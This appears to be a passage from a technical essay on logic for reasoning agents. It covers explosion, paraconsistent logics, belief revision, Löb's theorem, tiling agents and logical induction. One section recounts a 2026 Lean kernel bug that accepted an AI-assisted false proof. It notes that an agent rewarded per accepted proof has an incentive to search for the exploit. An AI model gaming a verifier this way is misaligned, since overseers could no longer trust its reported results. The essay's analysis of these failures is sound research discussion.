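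The chicken rule gives no protection either. A commenter on *pitfalls with proofs* notes that an agent with an inconsistent proof system can prove that it takes each of two mutually exclusive actions. It can also prove that it takes neither, so the rule makes it take whichever action it first proves it won't take. But in an ordinary program the rule fires only if the theory is inconsistent, so a designer can use it to detect the inconsistency and have the program log the event or shut down.

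Now give the four beliefs to a simpler program with a single rule:

```
facts = {"p", "not p", "q"}
rules = [("q", "r")]
while some (x, y) in rules has x in facts and y not in facts:
    add y to facts
```

This program adds r and stops. Every sentence still follows from its beliefs in classical logic, but it derives only one of them, because it has no rule that could produce "the valve is open, or action 1 pays 10". What the program derives depends on its rules, search order and time limit, whereas explosion describes what follows from its beliefs. Even a program with all the classical rules would not complete the four-line proof if it stopped at three lines.

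The simple program is safer because it can draw fewer conclusions. For example, it can't conclude that pump 2 is running from "pump 1 or pump 2 is running" and "pump 1 is not running". It can also still act badly when it holds both p and not-p. If the designer adds the rules "if p, open the drain" and "if not-p, close the drain", both apply, and the drain ends up in whichever position the program sets last.

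If the program keeps the classical rules, having it stop when it writes down a contradiction would not block the four-line proof, because no line of that proof contains one. *Wittgenstein, Peirce, and paradoxes of mathematical proof* (2022) credits Alan Turing with the general point that whatever a classical system can derive from a contradiction, it can also derive without passing through one.

### Turing's bridge

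*Contradictions and falling bridges* (Matthíasson, 2020) reconstructs an argument between Alan Turing and Ludwig Wittgenstein at Wittgenstein's 1939 Cambridge lectures on the foundations of mathematics. It began with the liar paradox, in which a man who says "I am lying" seems to be lying exactly if he isn't. Wittgenstein thought the paradox was harmless because nobody has to draw any conclusion from it. Turing answered that people usually take a contradiction as a sign that they have done something wrong.

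Turing agreed that the real harm would come only with an application, such as building a bridge. He also accepted that a system without contradictions doesn't guarantee a safe bridge. But he thought it "almost certain that if there are contradictions it will go wrong somewhere" (quoted from the lectures in *Formalizing common sense for scalable inconsistency-robust information integration*, 2008).

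In Matthíasson's example, engineers do a very long calculation in an inconsistent arithmetic. One line has 12 × 12 = 144, and a distant line has something equivalent to 12 × 12 ≠ 144. The engineers have resolved never to argue from a contradiction, but they don't notice this one. They combine the two lines, get an arbitrary number, and use it to design a bridge, which falls. Turing's own example was Gottlob Frege's logic, in which someone could use Russell's paradox, about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves, to derive a wrong multiplication.

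Wittgenstein replied that a bridge falls either because the engineers used a wrong natural law, such as a wrong coefficient, or because somebody calculated wrongly. He did not see what a third reason could be. The philosopher Charles Chihara, who sides with Turing, describes a third case, in which the engineers have good data and follow every rule of their system correctly, but the system leads them from truths to a falsehood. When they recheck their data and physical theories, they find no errors.

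Matthíasson defends Wittgenstein on both points. If the engineers have a proper rule against arguing from contradictions, the step that did so broke the rule, and a careful recheck will find it as it would a multiplication error. If their system yields F ≠ ma, the bridge falls because that statement is false, whether or not the system also yields F = ma. *Not a difference of opinion* (2024) reads Wittgenstein's exchange with Turing differently, arguing that Wittgenstein was not disputing Turing's claim that such disasters would occur.

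Chihara is right about a program that reasons classically. Each line of the proof that action 1 yields 10 follows the rules, so a checker that tests only for that will accept the proof. Matthíasson's defence applies to a different program, whose rules forbid either line 2 or line 4. The designer has to choose which line to forbid, and the rule behind each has legitimate uses.

The claim that only the falsehood does harm doesn't account for how far a contradiction can spread that harm. A wrong coefficient for steel spoils the calculations about steel, but in classical logic a contradiction about a valve can spoil every calculation. Still, Turing's "almost certain" is too strong for programs in general, because the program with one rule could run forever on its four beliefs without deriving anything false about the motor.

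### A proof checker that accepted False

The proof assistant Lean had a bug of this kind in July 2026. On 25 July, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's proof-checking kernel accepted the invalid disproof. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False.

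The bug was in how the kernel handled definitions of new data types. These definitions can have parameters, and for some nested definitions the kernel built an auxiliary type that left out any unused parameters. It therefore never checked the expressions supplied for them, and a meaningless expression there was enough to derive False. The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to get the kernel to accept "a proof of False, or any other theorem".

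People who wrote proofs in the usual way would not have run into the bug, because Lean's front end checks the parameters before the kernel receives them. To trigger it, one had to write code that sent the definition to the kernel directly. While the bug existed, the kernel would have accepted a proof of any statement, but ordinary work gave no sign of this. This gives some support to Wittgenstein's view that a contradiction doesn't spoil what people did before they found it. But the proof of False was available the whole time, and an agent that earns a reward for every accepted proof has a reason to search for it.

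The postmortem classifies the fault as an error in the program, not in Lean's underlying theory, so mathematicians can repair the program and keep the theory. That distinction would not have helped an agent that used Lean to decide what to believe, because such an agent acts on what the kernel accepts. Checking whether the agent is consistent requires examining the running code as well as the axioms.

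The usual precaution is to run a second, independently written checker. Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of one such checker, nanoda. Nanoda did check the expression that the kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug let it through. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

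A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because that part of its design was copied from the kernel. Lean's developers report the reverse for another error, where nanoda accepted the bogus proof but they believe lean4lean would not. A second checker therefore helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's. Such errors are also becoming easier to find. Six days before the fix for Kumar's bug, Lean (2026) had released a fix for a different bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

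### One set of beliefs, several remedies

Lean's developers could find the faulty code and correct it. The pump program may have no way of telling whether the sensor or the log is wrong, and the motor is getting hot. Logicians have proposed many ways to reason in the meantime, and they give different results for the four beliefs:

| Method | p | not-p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | yes | yes | yes | yes, with every other sentence |
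| What follows from all maximal consistent subsets | no | no | yes | yes |
| What follows from at least one such subset | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Forcing | yes | yes | yes | no |
| LP | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Minimally inconsistent LP | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Belief revision, with a ranking that favours the sensor | yes | no | yes | yes |

### Reasoning from the consistent parts

A maximal consistent subset is a consistent set of the agent's beliefs that would become inconsistent if another of the agent's beliefs were added. The pump program has two, {p, q, if q then r} and {not-p, q, if q then r}. In 1970 Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed using such subsets to reason from inconsistent premises. In the cautious version, the program accepts only what follows from every subset. It keeps q and r, since both subsets imply them, and gives up p and not-p.

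The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more permissive version, which accepts whatever follows from at least one subset. The program accepts p and accepts not-p, but doesn't accept "p and not-p", because no single subset contains both. This prevents explosion, but a program with the two rules about the drain would still receive both instructions. With the cautious version, it would receive neither and leave the drain alone.

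The results depend on how the beliefs are divided into sentences. Suppose the sensor reports "the valve is open and the pump is running" as one sentence. The two subsets are then {p and q, if q then r} and {not-p, if q then r}. The second no longer implies q or r, so the cautious program does not start the fan, even though none of its stored beliefs gives a reason to doubt q. Nuel Belnap proposed amending Rescher's strategy with a notion called conjunctive containment, but *Minimising disjunctive information* (2010) argues that the amendment faces the same objection Belnap had raised.

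The number of maximal consistent subsets can also grow quickly. With n separate conflicts like the one about the valve, the program has 2ⁿ of them, so 20 conflicts produce more than a million. In simple cases a designer can avoid listing them all, but only by knowing in advance which beliefs the conflicts affect.

Peter Schotch and Ray Jennings developed a related method, *forcing*, which divides the beliefs into as few consistent groups as possible, here two. A conclusion counts if, in every such division, at least one group implies it. One possible division is {p, q} and {not-p, if q then r}. Neither group implies r, so the program keeps all four beliefs but can't draw the conclusion it needs.

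In Bryson Brown and Graham Priest's method, *chunk and permeate*, the designer divides the sentences into groups and decides which ones may pass from one group to another. With the same two groups, if q may pass into the second, the program derives r there. If p could pass too, the second group would become inconsistent and imply everything, so the method suits a designer who already knows where the conflict is. Brown and Priest used it to reconstruct theories that scientists had worked with successfully, such as Leibniz's calculus, which needed infinitely small quantities to be both zero and not zero.

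### Allowing a statement to be both true and false

Priest's logic LP has three truth values: true, false and both. A conclusion follows if it has the value true or both whenever every premise does. If p has the value both, so does not-p. Some other sentence q can still be false, so p and not-p do not entail q, and explosion fails.

In LP, "if q then r" still means "not-q or r", so the program can no longer derive its useful conclusion, r. Let p and q have the value "both" and let r be false. Then p, not-p and q are partly true, and so is "not-q or r", because not-q also has the value "both". Since all four beliefs can be partly true while r is false, r does not follow from them. *Modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from A and "if A then B" to B, is therefore invalid for this conditional.

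Even without the conflict about the valve, a program that stored only q and "if q then r" could not derive r in LP. A designer who adopted LP to protect the program from a rare contradiction would therefore weaken its reasoning even when its beliefs were consistent.

Priest (1991), in *Minimally inconsistent LP*, repairs this by treating consistency as the default. In the definition that *Sequent-Type Calculi for Systems of Nonmonotonic Paraconsistent Logics* (2020) gives, an assignment of truth values counts only if it makes the beliefs at least partly true and no other such assignment gets by with "both" for only some of the same basic statements. For the pump program:

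1. p must have the value "both", because the program stores p and not-p.
2. Nothing else needs that value, so in every assignment that counts, q and r are either true or false.
3. q is at least partly true, so it is true, and not-q is false.
4. "Not-q or r" is at least partly true, so r is true.

The program recovers r and keeps both p and not-p. Priest shows that this logic agrees with classical logic when the beliefs are consistent, and that a set of beliefs entails every sentence under this logic only if it already does so under LP.

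New information can cancel old conclusions, unlike in classical logic, where adding an axiom never removes a theorem. If a second sensor reports that the pump is not running, q must have the value "both" as well. Then "not-q or r" can be partly true while r is false, so r no longer follows.

In Diderik Batens's *adaptive logics*, a reasoner can withdraw a conclusion without receiving any new premises. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, with the letters changed, has the premises a, "not-a or b", "not-b or c", not-c, and "c or d". A program may start with the last two and derive d, on condition that c turns out not to be contradictory. Later it derives b from the first two premises, and then c from b and the third. Since c contradicts not-c, the program has to withdraw d. In a proof, a mathematician can cross out the line. But if d was "the spare tank is empty" and the agent has already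 started filling the tank, withdrawing d doesn't recover the water. An agent using such a logic has to decide how long to reason before it acts, which the logic doesn't specify.

Newton da Costa and others took a third approach, the *logics of formal inconsistency*, in which the designer can mark individual statements as consistent. Explosion applies only to marked statements. If the program marks q, it can derive r in the classical way. If it marks p by mistake, every statement follows again.

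### Removing one of the beliefs

The program could also delete p or not-p and go on with classical logic. The best-known theory of such changes is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set that contains all of its own logical consequences. This works well when the set is consistent and a conflicting report arrives, because the agent can then give up just enough beliefs to accept the report without contradiction.

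The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that standard accounts of belief revision fail for inconsistent beliefs because they rely on classical logic, in which a contradiction implies every sentence. An agent that believes p, not-p and all their consequences therefore believes both "the pump is running" and "the pump is not running". Even if the first came from an instrument and the second only from the contradiction, nothing in the set of beliefs shows the difference.

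Sven Ove Hansson's *belief bases* avoid this by keeping only the sentences the agent stored. The pump program's base has two possible repairs, its maximal consistent subsets, and the program needs a ranking to choose between them. The designer might rank sensors above logs, or recent entries above old ones. If the ranking favours the sensor, the program deletes not-p, keeps p and q, and derives r. Without a ranking, it can keep what the two repairs share and give up both p and not-p. When a conflict involves more beliefs, the ranking has to compare more of them. With "every tank in the yard is full", "tank 7 is in the yard" and "tank 7 is empty", deleting any one of the three restores consistency.

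If the ranking is wrong, the program ends up with a consistent base that contains a falsehood. The repair also removes the disagreement about the valve, which a search could have exposed, so reasoning can no longer expose it unless the program has kept a record of what it deleted.

Programmers have built these ideas into *truth maintenance systems*, which store every conclusion with its reasons. When the program derives a contradiction, the system traces it back to the assumptions behind it and withdraws one of them, along with whatever depended on it. Johan de Kleer's version keeps everything and records that p and not-p can't both hold. The program can still use the conclusion r, because r rests only on q and "if q then r".

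*Active logic* divides reasoning into numbered steps. When p and not-p both appear at one step, the program records the conflict at the next step and carries neither forward, but it keeps q and r. Both systems detect a contradiction only after the program has derived it explicitly, so neither would have detected the conflict in the engineers' arithmetic until two lines contradicted each other.

### Acting on conclusions that conflict

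An agent that uses LP keeps both p and not-p, so its designer has to decide what it does with such a pair. The comments on *paraconsistent tiling agents very early draft* discuss this for an agent whose theory is a version of Peano arithmetic built on LP. The draft concerns a parent program that decides whether to trust a child program that reasons the same way. The agent takes an action a if it can prove "a achieves the goal".

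One commenter pointed out that such an agent doesn't check for contradictions. If it proves both "a achieves the goal" and "a does not achieve the goal", it takes a, because its code looks only for the first sentence. The commenter suggested requiring the agent to prove the stronger statement "a achieves the goal, and it is not the case that a fails to achieve it". The draft's author agreed that agents of this type need such a condition. But the commenter doubted that it would be enough, because it is hard to express that a "consistently" achieves the goal in a logic where a statement and its negation can both hold. In LP, the whole condition could have the value "both".

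A designer can put part of the test outside the logic by having the program search for a proof of each sentence separately and refuse to act if it finds both proofs. That test covers only proofs within the search limit.

Another commenter asked whether proving that an action achieves the goal ever guarantees that it does, and how the proposed theory was better than PA with an added axiom asserting that the whole theory, including that axiom, is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that extension of PA is inconsistent. The commenter was worried about the *procrastination paradox*, in which an agent keeps leaving a task to its later self because it can prove that the later self will see to it, and so never does the task. The draft's theory avoids explosion, but a theory that doesn't prove everything can still prove falsehoods, so avoiding explosion doesn't by itself rule out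 this kind of failure.

### Would dropping explosion prevent spurious proofs?

The agent that takes the five in the five-and-ten problem reasons in a consistent theory, so its spurious proof doesn't use explosion. *Spurious Counterfactuals* instead traces such proofs to the classical rule that a false statement implies any statement, and to Löb's theorem, which makes some of the resulting conditionals provable. Changing the logic would help only if it removed one of these sources.

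LP does not remove the first problem, since a conditional can still be true just because its antecedent is false. A theory that proves "A() ≠ 10" also proves "if A() = 10, then U() = 0". Modus ponens fails in LP, but this doesn't matter here because the agent never uses it. The agent's code only searches for the text of the conditional and compares payoffs.

Any logic that blocks explosion and keeps modus ponens must reject the inference from not-A to "if A then B". Otherwise, given both A and not-A, one could infer "if A then B" from not-A, and then B from A by modus ponens. Since B can be any statement, this is explosion.

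*Relevant logics* reject it because the premise has nothing to do with B. In these logics, which Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap developed, "if A then B" can be a logical truth only if A and B have some basic statement in common. The fact that 7 is odd is therefore no longer enough to make "If 7 is even, the tank is full" true. This seems to be exactly what is needed to solve the five-and-ten problem.

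But arithmetic supplies another route to the same conditional. Take again the agent that returns 5 when it finds a proof of the sentence P, which is "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The harmful half of P now has a proof in which the antecedent does real work:

1. Suppose the theory proves P. The agent finds the proof, so A() = 5 and U() = 5.
2. Suppose also that A() = 10.
3. Then 5 = 10. (from lines 1 and 2)
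4. Then 0 = 5. (subtracting 5 from both sides)
5. Then U() = 0. (from lines 1 and 4)
6. So if A() = 10, then U() = 0. (dropping the supposition in line 2)

The derivation uses only subtraction and the substitution of equals for equals, and line 3 depends on the assumption that A takes the ten. No line uses the rule that a false statement implies everything. A designer who wanted to block the derivation would have to restrict arithmetic as well as logic.

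### Löb's theorem in other logics

The other source of spurious proofs is Löb's theorem, and its proof never mentions negation. In the short version that *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) gives, the proof starts from a sentence L that is provably equivalent to □L → P, and the facts about □ then yield

□L → (□L → □P).

The next step shortens this to □L → □P, and the final step derives P by modus ponens. A ban on explosion restricts only what can be inferred from a statement and its negation, so it blocks none of these steps.

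The shortening step uses *contraction*, the rule that "if A, then if A then B" implies "if A then B". It lets a proof use the same supposition twice but count it once. Curry's paradox, the pattern behind the argument that Santa Claus exists, also depends on this rule. *Inconsistency Robustness in Foundations* (2009) identifies the step from "if C, then if C then P" to "if C then P" as contraction, where C is the self-referential sentence.

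Contraction holds in some relevant logics but not others. It holds in R, one of the standard ones. If an arithmetic based on R provides the sentence L and the usual facts about □, all stated with R's own conditional, then Löb's proof works there unchanged. The basic relevant logic B lacks contraction, so this proof fails in it, as does the six-line derivation above, which uses line 1 twice. Löb's theorem might still hold in an arithmetic based on B, because there might be another proof.

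The draft on tiling agents claimed that Löb's theorem must fail in arithmetic built on LP, since that theory proves □P → P for every P without proving everything. When a commenter asked which step of the proof fails, the author could only offer guesses, one being that the theory might lack the self-referential sentence L. A simpler candidate is modus ponens, which the proof needs at the end and which LP's conditional doesn't satisfy.

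The same author warned that a conditional with contraction would bring back Curry's paradox, and then suggested that the conditional of a logic called LP⊃ might work. According to *A survey of paraconsistent logics* (2011), that conditional satisfies modus ponens and the standard *deduction theorem*: if B follows from some premises together with A, then "if A then B" follows from those premises alone. These two properties imply contraction, so the suggested conditional is of the kind the author warned against. From "if A, then if A then B" and A, two uses of modus ponens give B, so by the deduction theorem, "if A then B" follows from the first premise alone.

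*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) keeps classical logic and changes what the agent may believe about its own beliefs. To keep the agent's beliefs consistent, the standard logic of belief, KD45, includes the axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. If the agent can form self-referential sentences, this axiom makes the logic inconsistent, just as a theory's proof of its own consistency makes the theory inconsistent. The agent believes every theorem of the logic, including the axiom, so by Löb's theorem it believes a contradiction, which the axiom rules out. Ahrenbach points out that Löb's theorem holds for such an agent whenever its beliefs obey the three rules that □ obeys in arithmetic. He constructs two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the problem by using weaker axioms.

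A designer writing down a logic of belief can leave out such an axiom, but that isn't possible for the proof-searching agent, because its □ refers to proofs in PA and the corresponding facts about those proofs are theorems of arithmetic.

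## Judging coherence when consistency cannot be proved

Whatever logic the designer picks, someone still has to decide what would count as the agent going wrong. People call an agent incoherent for at least four reasons:

- It stores a statement together with its negation.
- A contradiction follows from its beliefs, whether or not it has noticed.
- Its probabilities lead it to accept a set of bets on which it is certain to lose money.
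- Its choices defeat its own goals.

Suppose a warehouse program stores "the parcel weighs 12 kg" and "the parcel is three boxes of 5 kg each". It gives each belief a probability of 0.9, and it has to decide whether to use a lift that can carry 20 kg. Neither belief is the negation of the other, but together they imply 12 = 15. At a probability of 0.9, the program should pay up to 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the belief is true. Someone who sells it a ticket on each belief collects $1.80 and pays out at most $1, so the program loses at least 80 cents whatever the parcel weighs. It then uses the lift, which is the right choice on either belief. The agent that takes the five in the five-and-ten problem gets nearly the opposite results:

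| Standard | Parcel program | Agent that takes the five |
|---|---|---|
| It stores no statement with its negation | Passes | Passes |
| No contradiction follows from its beliefs | Fails | Passes, if PA is consistent |
| No set of bets guarantees it a loss | Fails | Passes, if it bets only on theorems |
| Its choices do not defeat its goals | Passes | Fails |

If the lift could carry only 13 kg, the parcel program might break it, so passing the last test here depended partly on luck.

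The tests about consequences and bets are too strict for any agent that needs time to think. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why, using the 87,653rd digit of π as an example. Probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2". A perfectly coherent agent must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A bookmaker who has worked out the digit can offer bets that are certain to win against an agent that hasn't. Every real program fails these two tests somewhere, so a designer needs either a weaker standard or some other assurance.

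### A car that waits for a proof of consistency

The most direct assurance of consistency would be a proof. A parable on a decision theory forum shows what happens when a program looks for one. An autonomous car has to choose between a fast route, which arrives at 1 pm, and a slow one, which arrives at 2 pm. It considers three possible arrival times for each route, which gives nine sentences of the form "if I take the fast route I arrive at this time, and if I take the slow route I arrive at that time". It checks them one at a time in random order. In the first version of the story, the car looks for a proof, up to a million characters long, that the sentence is consistent with its model of the world. If it finds one, it takes the route with the earlier arrival time in that sentence.

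A commenter pointed out that this search cannot succeed in a consistent theory. Let T be the car's theory and P one of the nine sentences.

1. Suppose T proves that T + P is consistent.
2. T also proves that every proof in T is a proof in T + P.
3. So T proves that T is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T is inconsistent.

If T is consistent, the car finds no proof of any of the nine sentences and never picks a route. If T is inconsistent, the car can find a proof of any sentence, provided the proof is short enough, so its route may depend on the shuffle. Similarly, a safety interlock that let an agent act only after it had proved its own theory consistent would, given a long enough search, let every inconsistent agent act while blocking every sound one.

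The commenter also thought consistency was too weak a test. Some sentences and their negations are both consistent with T, so a car that adopted everything consistent with its model would adopt contradictory beliefs. The writer replied that the car had no such rule of inference, but still revised the story so that the car looks for a proof of the sentence itself. The car can now choose a route, but it finds a proof that the fast route arrives at 3 pm and takes the slow one. The agent that takes the five makes the same mistake because of the same Löbian proof.

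An outside checker with a stronger theory can prove that the agent's theory is consistent, which the agent can't prove itself. For example, Peano arithmetic (PA) plus the axiom "PA is consistent" proves in one line that PA is consistent. But if PA were inconsistent, the stronger theory would be inconsistent too and would still prove this, so the proof can reassure only someone who already trusts the stronger theory.

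### Trusting a successor that uses the same theory

An agent can choose routes without proving its own consistency, but it runs into trouble when it has to decide whether to build a similar agent or rewrite its own program. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who designed the agent that needs only one proof to act, studied this problem in a draft announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They wanted "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

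Suppose the parent and its successor both use the theory T, and each takes an action only after proving that the action achieves the goal G. The parent tries to show that the successor will achieve G.

1. If the successor takes an action b, then T proves "b → G". (from the successor's code)
2. So if the successor takes b, then □(b → G).
3. To conclude that G holds, the parent needs □(b → G) → (b → G).
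4. By Löb's theorem, T proves that statement only if it already proves b → G.

The parent must therefore have a proof for every action the successor might take, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can find proofs the parent has not found. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) cites Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Vingean Principle*, which requires a theory of trust to cover cases where the parent can't predict what the successor will do.

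If the missing statements were added to T as axioms, so that T contained the whole reflection principle for itself, T would prove every statement, by Löb's theorem. A designer can avoid this by stacking theories. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axioms "if T₀ proves P, then P", build T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁, but not one that uses T₂. If the first agent uses T₁₀₀, it can be followed by a hundred successors, the last of which uses T₀ and cannot approve another agent that uses T₀.

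*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states the general result that, by the theorems of Gödel and Löb, each agent in the line can prove its successor's theory consistent only if that theory is weaker than its own. Each agent needs this proof because an inconsistent successor could prove that any action achieves the goal. But *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give two constructions of an endless line of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a deductive strength fixed at the start.

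The same paper suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then has to judge only whether a particular action has been approved, instead of granting general permission to act. For a program that rewrites itself, this could mean putting parts of its code off limits. A simple way to apply the restriction is to have the second agent hand over its proofs. The first agent can check a finished proof of b → G in its own theory, without assuming anything about the second agent's proofs in general. The drawback is that the first agent has to stay in charge of every action.

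The obstacle also affects models of agency that don't mention proofs. Ahrenbach shows that self-reference makes the knowledge logics S4 and S5 and the belief logic KD45 inconsistent. S4 and S5 include the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, which has the same form as □P → P. Kraus and Lehmann's combined logic of knowledge and belief also becomes inconsistent, and Ahrenbach says that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on a logic of this kind.

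Stuart Armstrong observed that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport use this to look for a way around it. They say one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. This gives a version of the standard about self-defeating choices, because a decision theory that recommends replacing itself is "in some sense inconsistent". Causal decision theory fails this test in Newcomb's problem, since an agent that expects to face the predictor would rather be an agent that takes only the closed box.

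Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem is about an agent that uses the version of updateless decision theory in which it chooses a whole policy at once. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if payoffs depend only on its behaviour, not on the program that produces it. They find this unsatisfying, because one calculation settles everything and the agent has no later decisions to trust.

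In the older version of the theory, the agent chooses one action at a time, and the result needs a stronger assumption. Suppose an agent must press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press will be red with probability q, red is worth 5q and green 10(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is above two thirds. An agent that expects to do this has a reason to rewrite itself. The theorem rules out such cases by assuming that an action belonging to a better policy always looks at least as good on its own. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", since it amounts to assuming that the agent thinks well of its own decisions. They describe all their results as mathematical sketches. Probability removes the Löbian obstacle,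 but it does not yet explain why an agent should trust its later choices.

### Beliefs as market prices

Logical induction is the most developed account of how an agent should assign such probabilities when it can't see all the consequences of its beliefs. Diffractor's market at the troll's bridge was a modified logical inductor. In the original version, the agent publishes a price for each sentence every day, and a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true. A *deductive process* releases theorems over time. By day n, for example, it might have released every sentence that has a PA proof of at most n characters.

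A trader is a program that orders shares based on the prices so far. Its computing time on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n. On any day, many assignments of "true" and "false" to sentences still fit the theorems released so far, and each assignment gives the trader's holdings a value. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound, meaning that it risks a limited amount and can gain without limit. A market is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

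*Logical Induction* illustrates this with a market that always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day t, the trader has spent about t/2 dollars by then, which is the most it could have lost. Its shares are now worth $1 each, and it gains another 50 cents every day forever.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose a share of "PA is consistent" costs 20 cents and a share of "PA is inconsistent" costs 30 cents. If PA is sound, it proves neither sentence, but it proves that exactly one of them holds. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth $10 in every truth assignment not yet ruled out. A trader who could keep buying at these prices would exploit the market, so in a logical inductor the sum of the two prices must approach $1.

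*Logical Induction* handles self-reference by requiring each trader's orders to vary continuously with prices. Without this requirement, traders could make large profits on a sentence that is true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents, by buying it below 50 cents and selling it at 50 cents or more. With the requirement, a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Each day, the algorithm looks for such prices against a single trader that combines a growing number of the individual traders. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper, states the main theorem that for every deductive process, some computable sequence of prices meets the criterion.

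The prices become coherent in the limit. The prices of provable sentences approach $1, those of refutable sentences approach zero, and if φ implies ψ, the final price of φ is no higher than that of ψ. On any given day, however, the prices can be badly incoherent. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program called prg and the claims "prg(7) = 0" and "prg(7) = 1". Coherence in the limit would allow both claims to be priced at $1 until the day someone evaluates prg(7). A person who sold one share of each at those prices would collect $2 and owe at most $1, so the agent would fail the test about bets while those prices held.

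The full criterion is stricter, but it also allows isolated mistakes, because a trader can gain only a finite amount from each one. If the market made the same mistake about prg(8), prg(9) and every later value, a simple trader could profit each time, and its total profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor therefore has to learn that such claims exclude each other, usually long before it can evaluate them.

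Certifying a logical inductor requires studying its algorithm, because a record of its prices cannot show that it meets the logical induction criterion. Changing the prices on the first thousand days changes any trader's gains by a bounded amount, so it does not affect whether the market meets the criterion.

### What a logical inductor believes about consistency

Garrabrant and colleagues prove three theorems relevant to the consistency question. Each concerns the probabilities that a logical inductor assigns when its deductive process enumerates the theorems of a consistent theory such as PA.

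- Choose any computable function f. As n grows, the probability on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1.
- The same is true of any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, including theories stronger than PA.
- If a fast program writes out a new inconsistent theory each day, the probability on day n that the nth theory is inconsistent approaches 1.

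The function f can grow extremely fast. The statement for day n could cover proofs of up to 10 to the power 10ⁿ symbols, which no computer could check.

The argument for the PA theorem is similar to the one about "1 + 1 = 2". If PA is consistent, each of these statements is true and a finite check proves it, so it eventually appears among the theorems. If the price kept dropping below 99 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the statement to be proved, collect $1 and buy again at the next drop. The trader would never risk more than a dollar and would gain at least a cent each time, without end.

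A logical inductor can believe every finite consistency statement without fully believing the general one. If PA is sound, the probability it assigns to "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. This is because logical inductors are *non-dogmatic*, which means they keep some doubt about anything the theory neither proves nor refutes. PA⁺, which is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", is also a consistent theory, so the inductor always gives it some probability.

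Haim Gaifman proposed that a good reasoner's belief in a general claim should approach certainty as the reasoner sees more and more of the claim's instances. "No number codes a proof of a contradiction" is such a claim. Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm cannot satisfy Gaifman's condition, and cite a proof by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that no computable method can combine the condition with non-dogmatism and even a weak form of coherence.

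An agent built this way can therefore act on the assumption that its next million steps of reasoning will be free of contradiction, and no Löbian argument makes that belief inconsistent. But the guarantee does not specify when the probability will become high, and "Logical Induction" describes the known bounds as poor. The guarantee also assumes that PA is consistent, which is the point in question. If PA is inconsistent, then once the deductive process has released a sentence and its negation, no assignment of "true" and "false" fits what it has released, and no further gains can be calculated. No trader's gains can then grow without limit, so any prices meet the criterion.

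Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. It wastes computing time and cannot prioritize the questions that matter for a decision. An agent that uses it may still choose badly, as Demski argued about the troll's bridge.

### Can it be rational to hold inconsistent beliefs?

A logical inductor expresses doubt about its theory as a probability. An agent that either believes a statement or doesn't cannot express doubt this way, and some philosophers conclude that it may rationally hold inconsistent beliefs. The best-known case is the *preface paradox*, which David Makinson described in 1965. An author has checked every claim in a book and believes each of them. The author also knows that careful books nearly always contain mistakes, and says in the preface that this one surely does too, so the claims and the preface cannot all be true.

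Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The author can coherently assign a probability of 0.99 to each claim and about 0.95 to "at least one claim is false", and no bookmaker can use these probabilities to guarantee the author a loss. A contradiction arises only when the author turns each high probability into an outright belief.

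Restoring consistency would make the author's beliefs worse. Dropping the preface means giving up a statement that is 95% likely to be true. The pump program's cautious method, which keeps only what follows from every maximal consistent subset, would make the author give up all 300 claims as well as the preface. Each claim is missing from one of those subsets because the preface and the other 299 claims together imply that it is false.

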